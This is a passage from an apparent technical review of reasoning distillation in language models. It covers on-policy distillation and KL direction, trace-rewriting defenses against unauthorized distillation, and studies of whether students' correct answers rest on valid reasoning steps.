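Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025), in *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, tested whether white-box distillation, which trains a student to match its teacher's probability distributions, works better on text that includes written reasoning. OpenAI's Codex wrote the reasoning, so it came from neither the teacher nor the student. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 17.8% before training, 23.1% after distillation on answers alone and 24.4% with reasoning included. Its teacher scored 47.4%.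 Most of the student's gain therefore came without the reasoning, which added only 1.3 points. The researchers reported results for the saved version of each student that scored best on the test itself, which favors every trained student.

On-policy distillation applies the KL divergence to the student's own attempts. For each problem x, the student samples an attempt y, and the teacher reads the attempt and gives its own distribution q for every next token:

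$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

The version that takes the least computation computes log p_θ(y_i) − log q(y_i) for only the token the student wrote, which equals the divergence on average. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked about as well as comparing up to 64 tokens at each position.

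The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence here is the reverse one because the student's distribution comes first. The forward divergence, D_KL(q‖p), puts the teacher's first. Ordinary imitation minimizes the forward divergence on average, up to a constant, because it trains the student on tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution.

Suppose a student has just written "Giving 6 away leaves 32." in the pens problem, and the only possible next tokens are "Wait" and "So":

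| Student's probabilities (Wait / So) | Teacher's probabilities (Wait / So) | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The forward divergence is larger when the student rarely writes a token the teacher would often write, while the reverse divergence is larger when the student often writes a token the teacher would rarely write. In the first row, the forward divergence pushes up the student's raw score for "Wait" with a strength of 0.49, compared with only about 0.05 for the reverse divergence. If the student never writes "Wait", training on the reverse divergence does little to make it start.

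Both divergences are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so neither shares the bias of RLKD's structure reward toward a single plan.

### Correcting mistakes the teacher never makes

A teacher that subtracts reliably will almost never write the wrong "leaves 32", so its traces can't show a student what to do after that mistake. Even a student with only a 1% chance at each step of leaving the kind of text it trained on will have done so in 63% of traces after 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). On-policy distillation trains the student on these situations. The teacher penalizes the wrong 32, and the student can learn from the text that follows to go back and check.

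Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports an example in which a student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding tokens. This resembles step-level supervision, but nobody has to label the steps.

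The method became prominent with the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on fixed teacher outputs and continued in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher outputs | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
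| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the compute, although it needs a strong teacher. The developers also say that it widened the range of problems the student could solve, because pass@64 rose by one problem on each AIME exam, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

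Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with a student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after imitating 400,000 traces. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, the company estimated that imitation would need about 2 million traces to reach the same score. It also estimated that imitation would take 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the traces already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still has to write them. Both ratios cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the first 400,000 traces, which both methods need, lowers them to about 3.4 and 4.4.

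### When the teacher's scores don't help

Later work found that on-policy distillation often fails, even with a strong teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how close a teacher is to its student by the overlap between the tokens to which the two models assign the highest probability at each point in the student's text. They compared two teachers of similar strength for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The one with the higher initial overlap produced the better student, and the other never caught up.

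Overlap was not sufficient, however. DeepSeek-AI's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nothing from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the same release, which had trained on the same data. It did learn from JustRL-1.5B, which is the same small model after further reinforcement learning. JustRL-1.5B is slightly weaker than the 7-billion-parameter model, yet the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. When the researchers made JustRL-1.5B the student, learning from either DeepSeek model returned it to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than JustRL-1.5B. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher must both reason similarly to the student and offer it something new.

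Long attempts by the student cause another problem, because the teacher has to score text it would not have written. Training worked best when attempts were limited to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, it became unstable, starting at the ends of the attempts. When the teacher took over an attempt after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. This decline limits how far the teacher can repair a long trace, although some of it is unavoidable because a late takeover leaves less of the solution to improve.

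Ordinary imitation can prepare the student for on-policy distillation, which worked better throughout when Li, Zuo and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Hong, Motwani and colleagues found that this preparation can help even when it barely improves the student's accuracy at first. Without it, a weak student may copy the teacher's local habits and drift into incoherent text, where the teacher's scores are no longer useful. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training on a logic puzzle but then partly recovered.

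### Whether closeness competes with structure

Closeness and structure are hard to separate using perplexity, because the probability of a trace depends on the order of its steps as well as its wording. When Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled the steps, they almost certainly made the traces harder for the student to predict. Some of the harm they attributed to lost structure could therefore have come from this reduction in closeness.

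On-policy distillation offers a cleaner comparison because the student writes the text itself. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used an artificial arithmetic to separate content from structure, meaning which steps depend on which. The facts were random tables that gave one digit for each pair of digits, so a model could only memorize them. The initial student knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the last result. It could not solve trees, where separate results have to be kept and combined later, as in the version of the pens problem with two aunts and three cousins.

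The teachers were copies of this student with extra training. One learned to solve trees using the familiar tables, and another learned five new tables. Averaged over four models, students of the first teacher solved 79.1% of problems with tree shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. Students of the second answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables. As a control, the researchers used an unchanged copy of the student, the closest possible teacher, and its students solved 0.7% of the new trees.

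Tang and Yang then varied the divergence and the source of the text separately. Switching from reverse to forward divergence raised recall of the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. It made no difference whether the student or the teacher had written the text. For trees, the direction of the divergence made little difference for Qwen3-4B (76.8% and 76.4% on the student's own text). Training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised accuracy on trees in three of four comparisons and made correct solutions more probable in all four. Training on its own text therefore helped the student organize steps but not learn facts.

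The evidence from ordinary problems is weaker. On 201 competition problems, on-policy distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. Its teacher scored 43.8%. A similar attempt to teach facts from 2026 left the student's recall slightly lower.

These results suggest that closeness complements structure as an explanation rather than replacing it. Closeness affects how easily the student can learn from the teacher, but the teacher must still provide something the student lacks, which can include the order and dependence of steps. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in where teachers' corrections to a student's text were strongest. For teachers that helped, the strongest corrections were concentrated at the openings of sentences and at moves that manage the reasoning. For larger teachers that helped little, they fell more often on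 technical content, such as digits and recalled facts, and the corrections tended to cancel out when training averaged them. The comparison covers only two students with two teachers each, and the helpful teachers had all had further reinforcement learning, so it can't show that the kind of correction made the difference.

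## How far a trace can be rewritten before students stop learning from it

Researchers can learn which property of a trace a student depends on by rewriting the trace and keeping its answer. If students depend mainly on structure, new wording should do little harm as long as the steps stay intact and in order. If they depend on how closely the trace resembles their own text, an unfamiliar style should hurt learning even when every step is kept. Shuffling the steps can't separate these explanations, because it both disrupts the structure and makes the trace less like the student's own text.

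### Four levels of rewriting

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten traces in four ways. They define "structure" as the division into steps, the local order of the steps and the overall plan. In structural preservation, the model may only delete redundant words. In structural editing, it may delete, condense or merge steps. In semantic fusion, it must keep only the key information, so the pens trace might become "3 × 12 − 6 = 30, so each person gets 6". In framework replacement, it discards the original solution and writes a new one under headings such as "Analysis", "Reflection" and "Summary".

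The main students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with LoRA. They learned either from 5,000 short traces in Natural Reasoning, a general question collection, or from the long traces in LIMO, a smaller set of hard mathematics problems. The general tests were GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are the average scores when the rewriter aimed for half the original length:

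| Student and traces | Tests | Not shortened | Structure preserved | Steps edited | Steps fused | Framework replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, short | Mathematics | 67.1 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, short | Mathematics | 53.1 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama 8B, short | General | 35.4 | 38.2 | 40.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, short | General | 33.6 | 41.0 | 48.7 | 43.3 | 46.4 |
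| Llama 8B, long | Mathematics | 27.1 | 20.9 | 23.9 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, long | Mathematics | 27.0 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| Llama 8B, long | General | 40.4 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, long | General | 38.9 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.9 |

### When compression helped and when it hurt

Lyu and colleagues conclude that mathematics scores fall steadily as rewriting goes deeper. With short traces, however, editing steps and fusing them have about the same effect, and only replacing the framework is clearly more harmful. In one problem, students had to add three values of the function (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The student trained on replaced frameworks answered that the sum was undefined because the function is undefined at x = 2, even though that was not one of the three points. The student trained on structure-preserving traces substituted the numbers and got 14/3.

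Length is a confound here, because the rewriter didn't always reach its target. When the target was half the original length, it kept 76% of the text with structure preserved but only 57% with steps edited and 61% with steps fused. At the mildest setting, all three methods kept 93% or 94%, and the Llama student still scored 66.9 with structure preserved, 59.0 with steps edited and 61.8 with steps fused. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between preserving and reworking the steps. The small Qwen student's corresponding scores were 50.6, 48.1 and 49.9, too close to tell apart.

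Wrong answers don't explain the losses either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether each rewritten trace reached the same answer as the original, without being told how deep the rewriting was. In the order of the table's columns, the four kinds of rewriting preserved 99%, 91%, 98% and 93% of the answers in short traces, and 94%, 91%, 87% and 86% in long ones. Fusing the steps of short traces changed only 2% of answers but lowered the Llama student's score by 9 points. The judge compared only final answers, so it could have missed errors or gaps in the steps.

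Rewriting short traces often improved scores on general tests, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of noise. The small Qwen student gained up to 15 points. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained nothing, and the Llama student's score with fused steps dropped from 43.0 at the mildest compression to 22.9. Most of the rewriting prompts also asked for a separate answer section at the end, so clearer final answers may explain part of the gains.

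With long traces, the depth of rewriting made no consistent difference. The mathematics average includes only 30 AIME and 40 AMC problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Reflective steps, such as those containing "wait", made up 30% of the steps in long traces. When the researchers also varied how many of these steps their deletion methods removed, mathematics scores changed by at most 1.6 points. This is no sign that students depend on the pattern of checking, but the test is too noisy to rule it out.

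The study also contains evidence that content matters. One method deleted words from short traces according to how predictable the words were. When the target was to delete half the words, the Llama student's mathematics score fell to 33.3. Protecting numbers, symbols and logical words such as "therefore" from deletion raised the score to 60.8. Both versions kept the remaining words in their original order.

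To confirm that the four kinds of rewriting differ in depth, Lyu and colleagues measured how much of each rewritten trace repeats the original word for word in runs of at least five tokens. For short traces, the median was 64% when the rewriting preserved structure, and 23%, 12% and 4% for the three deeper kinds. But this overlap measures only wording, and deeper rewriting changed style and structure together, so either change could explain the losses.

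### Conclusions before derivations

Research on protecting commercial models provides stronger tests. Companies that sell access to a model often hide or summarize its traces so that competitors can't train on them. Some researchers would rather show users a full trace, so they look for changes that make it much less useful for training a student but almost as useful to a human reader.

In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o both to move intermediate conclusions in front of their derivations and to turn self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Let's" into impersonal statements. The pens trace might then begin "There are 30 pens to share", followed by the multiplication and the subtraction. A reader can follow this easily, but a student that copies it has to write 30 before calculating it.

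The researchers trained five Qwen students, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 traces. Average scores over mathematics, coding and science tests fell by 6 to 11 points. On AIME 2024, the largest student's score dropped from 54.2 to 46.9. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6 after training on 114,000 rewritten traces from another collection, still below the 49.9 it averaged after training on the 17,000 intact ones.

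In most comparisons across 31 completed questionnaires, readers rated the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. The rewriting did not change the final answers. Using a small model trained to do the rewriting added about 4% to the computation.

Ding and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so their result can't show how much of the harm came from reordering. When Li, Cao and colleagues removed only stock words, their student lost about a third of its gain. Some of the reordering may also be harmless. In one published example, the sentence that moves to the front only states the goal of the problem, which a student can write without calculating anything.

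The result still fits poorly with the view that what matters is how close a trace is to the student. Ding and colleagues found that students give self-talk words an unusually low probability. Removing these words should therefore bring a trace closer to the student, although moving the conclusions probably has the opposite effect.

### Changing the vocabulary

To find the most damaging rewriting instruction, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model generate candidates and scored each one by how much it lowered the accuracy of small test students. The highest-scoring instruction specified an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" and included nothing about the order of the steps. The teacher was DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b,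 rewrote its traces.

| Student | Test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

On GSM8K, the rewritten traces retained only 6% to 11% of the advantage that the original traces have over bare answers. The teacher's own score rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A language model's average rating of the traces' quality fell only from 4.01 to 3.83 out of 5. No people rated the traces, and the instruction calls for text that is unclear to non-specialists.

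This is weaker support for closeness than it seems, because perplexity alone doesn't predict the harm to students. The traces' average perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.33 to 3.79, but a simpler instruction, which just asked for traces that would be unhelpful for distillation, produced a perplexity of 4.24 and did less harm.

Ma and colleagues also prompted the teacher to solve the problems in the technical style from the start. Students trained on those traces scored within 3% of those trained on ordinary ones. Yet when the same 7-billion-parameter model rewrote finished traces, the Llama student's GSM8K score fell from 57.7 to 30.2. Either the teacher mostly didn't use the style while solving problems, or rewriting removes something besides the familiar wording. The instruction doesn't require the rewriter to keep every calculation, and a rewriter that corrects mistakes changes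 content.

### Editing the skeleton of a trace

*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) targets structure more explicitly, in the sense of which steps a trace contains and how they depend on each other. A small model reduces each trace to a dependency graph of short claims. An algorithm merges neighboring claims into blocks, and the teacher turns the blocks back into prose. The teacher was the same as in Ma and colleagues' study. The table shows students' scores as the researchers added each stage:

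| Student and test | Original traces | Claims only | Claims turned into prose | Claims merged, then turned into prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.3 | 44.3 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.2 | 48.3 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.7 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.3 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

Reducing the trace to claims lowers scores the most in every row, and this happens before any deliberate change to the order. The small model is prompted at that stage to leave out detailed calculations, so much of the loss probably comes from missing content. Merging, the stage that most directly alters the structure, lowers scores by 0.6 to 17.8 points.

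The prose stage combines several kinds of damage. The prompt instructs the teacher to write in a technical style with few digits, no full derivations and no connecting words such as "therefore", and to decide at random whether to put the conclusion first and whether to interleave separate lines of reasoning. But the teacher may not have followed these instructions. In a published example about the paws of 12 circus dogs, the edited trace is in plain first-person prose, gives every calculation in order and then checks them. If this teacher often fails to write in a technical style when prompted to, that would also explain why its "technical" solutions did so little harm in Ma and colleagues' test.

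The teacher's accuracy stays the same because the method copies the original answer to the end of the edited trace. ChatGPT-5.5 Instant rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals. These ratings are weak evidence of what users lose, since a trace without its derivation can sound natural and still be hard to verify.

### Style, detours and digressions

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) change the style of the teacher, Google's Gemma-3-12B, while it is writing. They collect ordinary and styled answers to the same 200 problems and compute the average difference between the teacher's internal activations for the two sets. They then add this difference to the activations as the teacher writes later answers, which shifts those answers toward the style.

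They describe all four of their changes as stylistic, but only two mainly affect wording. One uses technical jargon, and the other, "scratchpad", is written as informal thinking aloud without backtracking. In the "dead-end" style, the trace reaches a wrong number and then starts again, and in the "distractor" style, it begins with an unrelated subject. Both add steps, so they change content and structure as well as style.

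When trained on an equal mix of the four changes, three of the four students lost about 9% to 11% on GSM8K, and the strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. The distractor was the most damaging change on GSM8K, lowering Qwen2.5-3B's score by up to 32%, while the dead end was generally the most damaging on MATH-500. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the scratchpad style did more harm than the dead end on both tests. Changes in wording can therefore lower scores substantially, but the added steps did more harm to most students.

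The teacher's accuracy fell only slightly with the mixed styles, and about 1% of its responses lacked a final answer. Ordinary users would be unaffected if the company could apply the change only to suspected copiers, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector for this rather than building one. The defense also has to alter most of the training responses to work. When it altered half or fewer, students did about as well as with ordinary ones. Students can apparently learn from whatever remains intact, as with the corrupted digits in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment.

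Most of the harm was reversible. Students learned well from the altered traces after Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrote them in plain language, with instructions to remove irrelevant passages but keep every calculation and the order of the steps. The altered traces therefore still contained the useful steps, but students couldn't extract them from the unfamiliar or irrelevant text. A weaker paraphrasing model, which only substituted words and reordered sentences, didn't restore the scores.

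### Comparing the losses

The table puts the main results together:

| Change | Student and test | Student's loss | Cost to readers or teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework replaced | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 67.1 to 49.4 | 7% of answers changed |
| Conclusions first, self-talk removed | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four tests | 46.0 to 35.8 | Most readers found the information comparable |
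| Technical vocabulary | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 to 8.6 | Quality rating fell from 4.01 to 3.83; teacher's accuracy rose |
| Skeleton edited | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 66.3 to 19.0 | Naturalness fell by up to 6.2%; accuracy unchanged |
| Four mixed styles | Three students, GSM8K | About 9% to 11% | Slightly lower teacher accuracy |

The students, tests and amounts of damage differ too much to conclude that vocabulary matters more than order, although these numbers point that way and would favor closeness. The two largest losses come from small base models, which had no training as assistants to rely on. Even the same Llama student, trained on ordinary traces from the same teacher, scored 57.7 in one study and 66.3 in the other.

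These studies also compare students trained on altered traces with students trained on intact ones, but not with the student before training. A low score could therefore mean that the student learned nothing, or that it learned a writing style that impairs abilities it already had. For example, a student that copies a dense technical style has to do its own arithmetic in that style at test time.

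The best-supported conclusion is that students need the calculations written out in wording they can follow. Removing numbers or derivations hurt performance in both studies that tested it, and restoring plain wording recovered most of the performance lost when the style was altered. None of these experiments isolates the effect of step order.

### An experiment with equal damage

A fair comparison would damage order, content and style separately, and by the same amount. The pens trace shows how to do this without changing the final answer:

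| Damage | Trace |
|---|---|
| None | Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 30. So 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. |
| Order | Giving 6 away leaves 30. Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. So 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. |
| Content | Three boxes of 12 make 38 pens. Giving 8 away leaves 30. So 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. |
| Style | Three receptacles of 12 aggregate to 36 pens. Alienating 6 leaves 30. Hence 30 ÷ 5 apportions 6 each. |

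In the content version, two false numbers cancel out, so the subtraction is still valid and each step still builds on the one before.

The common scale could be the rise in the imitation loss of the untrained student. With y as the intact trace, ỹ as the damaged one and θ₀ as the student's parameters before training, the amount of damage is

$$D = \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(\tilde y \mid x)$$

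The researchers would alter more or fewer sentences until D was the same for all three kinds of damage. Existing studies probably come nowhere near matching it. The rise in perplexity from 2.33 to 3.79 in Ma and colleagues' traces adds about 0.49 to the loss per token, or 97 over a trace of 200 tokens. Replacing a digit that the student gives a probability of 0.9 with one at 0.01 adds only 4.5 to the total loss. Matching the change in vocabulary would take about 22 such replacements, and many short solutions contain fewer digits than that, so the experiment would have to use much milder changes in style.

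The experiment would also need traces of equal length, several amounts of damage, and both base and instruction-tuned students from more than one family. Another set of traces should swap only steps that don't depend on each other, to separate the effect of order from that of dependency. Testing on all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set would reduce the standard error of the difference between two students to about 1 point, and repeated training runs would show how much scores vary between runs by chance. Finally, each student could train briefly on a few intact solutions. If its score then recovered, the damage had mainly affected how it writes.

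D measures closeness to the student, so the two views predict different results. If closeness is all that matters, changes with the same D should do equal harm, whatever they alter. If students depend on structure, changing the order should hurt more than changing the content or style at the same D, and swapping independent steps should do little harm. If the false numbers hurt most, students depend more on correct content than either view predicts.

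## Whether students with right answers have valid steps

Nearly all of the experiments so far measure the accuracy of students' final answers, but a right answer can follow wrong steps, as in the pens trace where 38 and 8 replace 36 and 6. A student that wrote such traces would get full marks without learning its teacher's logic.

A trace is valid if every step follows from the problem and from earlier steps. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A student that had seen the pens problem before could recall the answer, 6, and then write a valid derivation that isn't faithful. If a student actually subtracted 8 from 38 and wrote that step down, its trace would be faithful but invalid. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that claims about reasoning ability depend most directly on validity, and they recommend checking it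 mechanically wherever possible.

Researchers can rarely check the steps in ordinary traces automatically, because no program can reliably decide whether each sentence of loose prose follows from the one before. They therefore use tasks where a program can compare every step with a known correct one.

### Question answering in two steps

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) splits question answering into a classification step and a retrieval step. One of its questions lists a man's jobs with dates and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. In the correct trace, the classification step labels the relation in time as "during", and the retrieval step finds the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

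The researchers generated these traces with a rule, so this part of the study has no teacher model. For a second training set, they put a wrong category and a wrong fact in each trace but kept the right answer. Training on a teacher's wrong answers is the opposite case, since mostly sound steps can lead to a wrong result. Both sets have the same structure, a fixed sequence of two steps, and differ only in content.

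The three datasets are CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time), MS MARCO (real search queries with passages to read) and bAbI (short artificial stories that test simple deduction). The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Student and dataset | Untrained | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
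| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | – | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MS MARCO | 0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MS MARCO | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and worse in three. But training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five rows, which suggests that most of these tasks hardly need a trace. If a student can find the answer while reading the passage, errors in what it writes before answering will do little harm. The clear exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MS MARCO, where traces helped a great deal. Even there, incorrect traces produced about three-quarters of the gain that correct traces did over training on answers alone.

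Bhambri and colleagues' main result is that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. They don't show how they calculated this figure, which could be the share of all problems with both a correct trace and a correct answer, or the share of correct traces that were followed by a correct answer. Their results for separate datasets are clearer. On bAbI, 71.5% of problems had a correct answer after an incorrect trace, and only 22.6% had a correct answer after a correct trace. Students trained on correct traces retrieved the right facts only 24.7% of the time but answered 94.4% of the questions correctly.

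Some of the trace scores are hard to explain. On MS MARCO, students trained on incorrect facts retrieved the correct facts more often than students trained on correct facts (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama-3.2-1B). This casts some doubt on how well the retrieval score measures correctness. The researchers also found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers, but they tested only students trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers, so one would expect no association.

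### What readers find easy to follow

In the same study, Bhambri and colleagues tested whether the traces that train students best are also the easiest to read. They compared four kinds of trace for CoTemp QA: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and the correct traces generated by rules. They split 100 people into four groups of 25, and each group rated one kind of trace for the same five questions on five-point scales.

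DeepSeek-R1's traces produced the most accurate student in every case except Qwen3-8B, while the rule-written traces produced the least accurate ones. However, readers rated the rule-written traces as more interpretable (an average of 4.8, compared with 3.4 for DeepSeek-R1's) and less mentally demanding (2.5, compared with 4.6).

Length probably explains much of the difference in ratings. A rule-written trace is a couple of sentences long, whereas a DeepSeek-R1 trace goes through the dates of one job after another. The longer trace may teach more because it includes this comparison of dates, which the rule-written trace leaves out. The ratings measure how easy a trace felt to follow, and the researchers didn't test whether readers could spot a wrong step.

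### The manatees of the salt marsh

Problems that need a chain of calculations are a better test because a trace is more useful to students solving them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems, each with a graph of which quantities depend on which. In this study, "structure" means this graph.

In their main example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. A further sentence, about walruses in an estuary, is irrelevant. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

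| Step | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| 2 | Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| 3 | Salivary glands per manatee | 21 |
| 4 | Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16 |
| 5 | Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14 |

A checker applies four tests to the trace. The trace must use only quantities it has already defined, and each step must use exactly the inputs the graph prescribes. The arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end by defining the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic test. Adding manatees instead of salivary glands to ilea in step 4 would fail the input test, even though both numbers are 21.

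Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The generator wrote the training traces, all of them valid, and so took the place of a teacher. The researchers then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several levels of difficulty:

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with valid traces | Share of right answers with invalid traces |
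|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

A right answer is therefore good evidence of a valid trace on problems like those in training, but much weaker evidence on longer ones. Validity and correctness are still strongly related. The researchers' counts for problems with 23 operations imply that 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

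### How an answer survives a wrong step

At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Nearly half of these traces had defects that a reader could find without looking at the problem, usually an undefined symbol or another error that made the trace unreadable to the checker. Another 377 looked sound on their own but used the wrong inputs at some step. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one or give the same result. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the mistake didn't affect the answer.

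Such coincidences are more likely in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic, because every quantity has one of only 23 values and about 15% of the answers are zero. The 31.6% figure is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary sums. The models here also gave right answers with valid traces on only 39.7% of problems at 23 operations, while iGSM's developers reported 76.8% with the same training recipe. Better-trained models might therefore write fewer invalid traces, but doubling the length of training lowered the share of right answers with invalid traces only to about 29%.

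Puduppully and colleagues also tested how the models choose their steps. iGSM's developers had taken the absence of unnecessary steps as a sign of planning, but the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. Puduppully and colleagues therefore trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of that model's own traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. This shows that the models choose their steps partly by copying the training traces.

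They also changed the question at the end of a problem to ask about a different quantity. The model trained on minimal traces sometimes still calculated quantities needed for the original question. But even in the harder version of this test, more than 90% of the traces with right answers contained no unnecessary steps, so the model had learned more than a fixed procedure for solving the problem.

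### Shuffled and swapped traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on traces that could not be valid. For the shuffled sets, they replaced the opening sentences of each trace with one block of the same tokens in random order. Because the block always ends at the end of a sentence, shuffling a nominal 10% of the sentences destroys about 21% of the tokens. For the swapped set, they gave each problem a trace from an unrelated one. The models learned to write traces of the same kind, and none of those traces passed the checker. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

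| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

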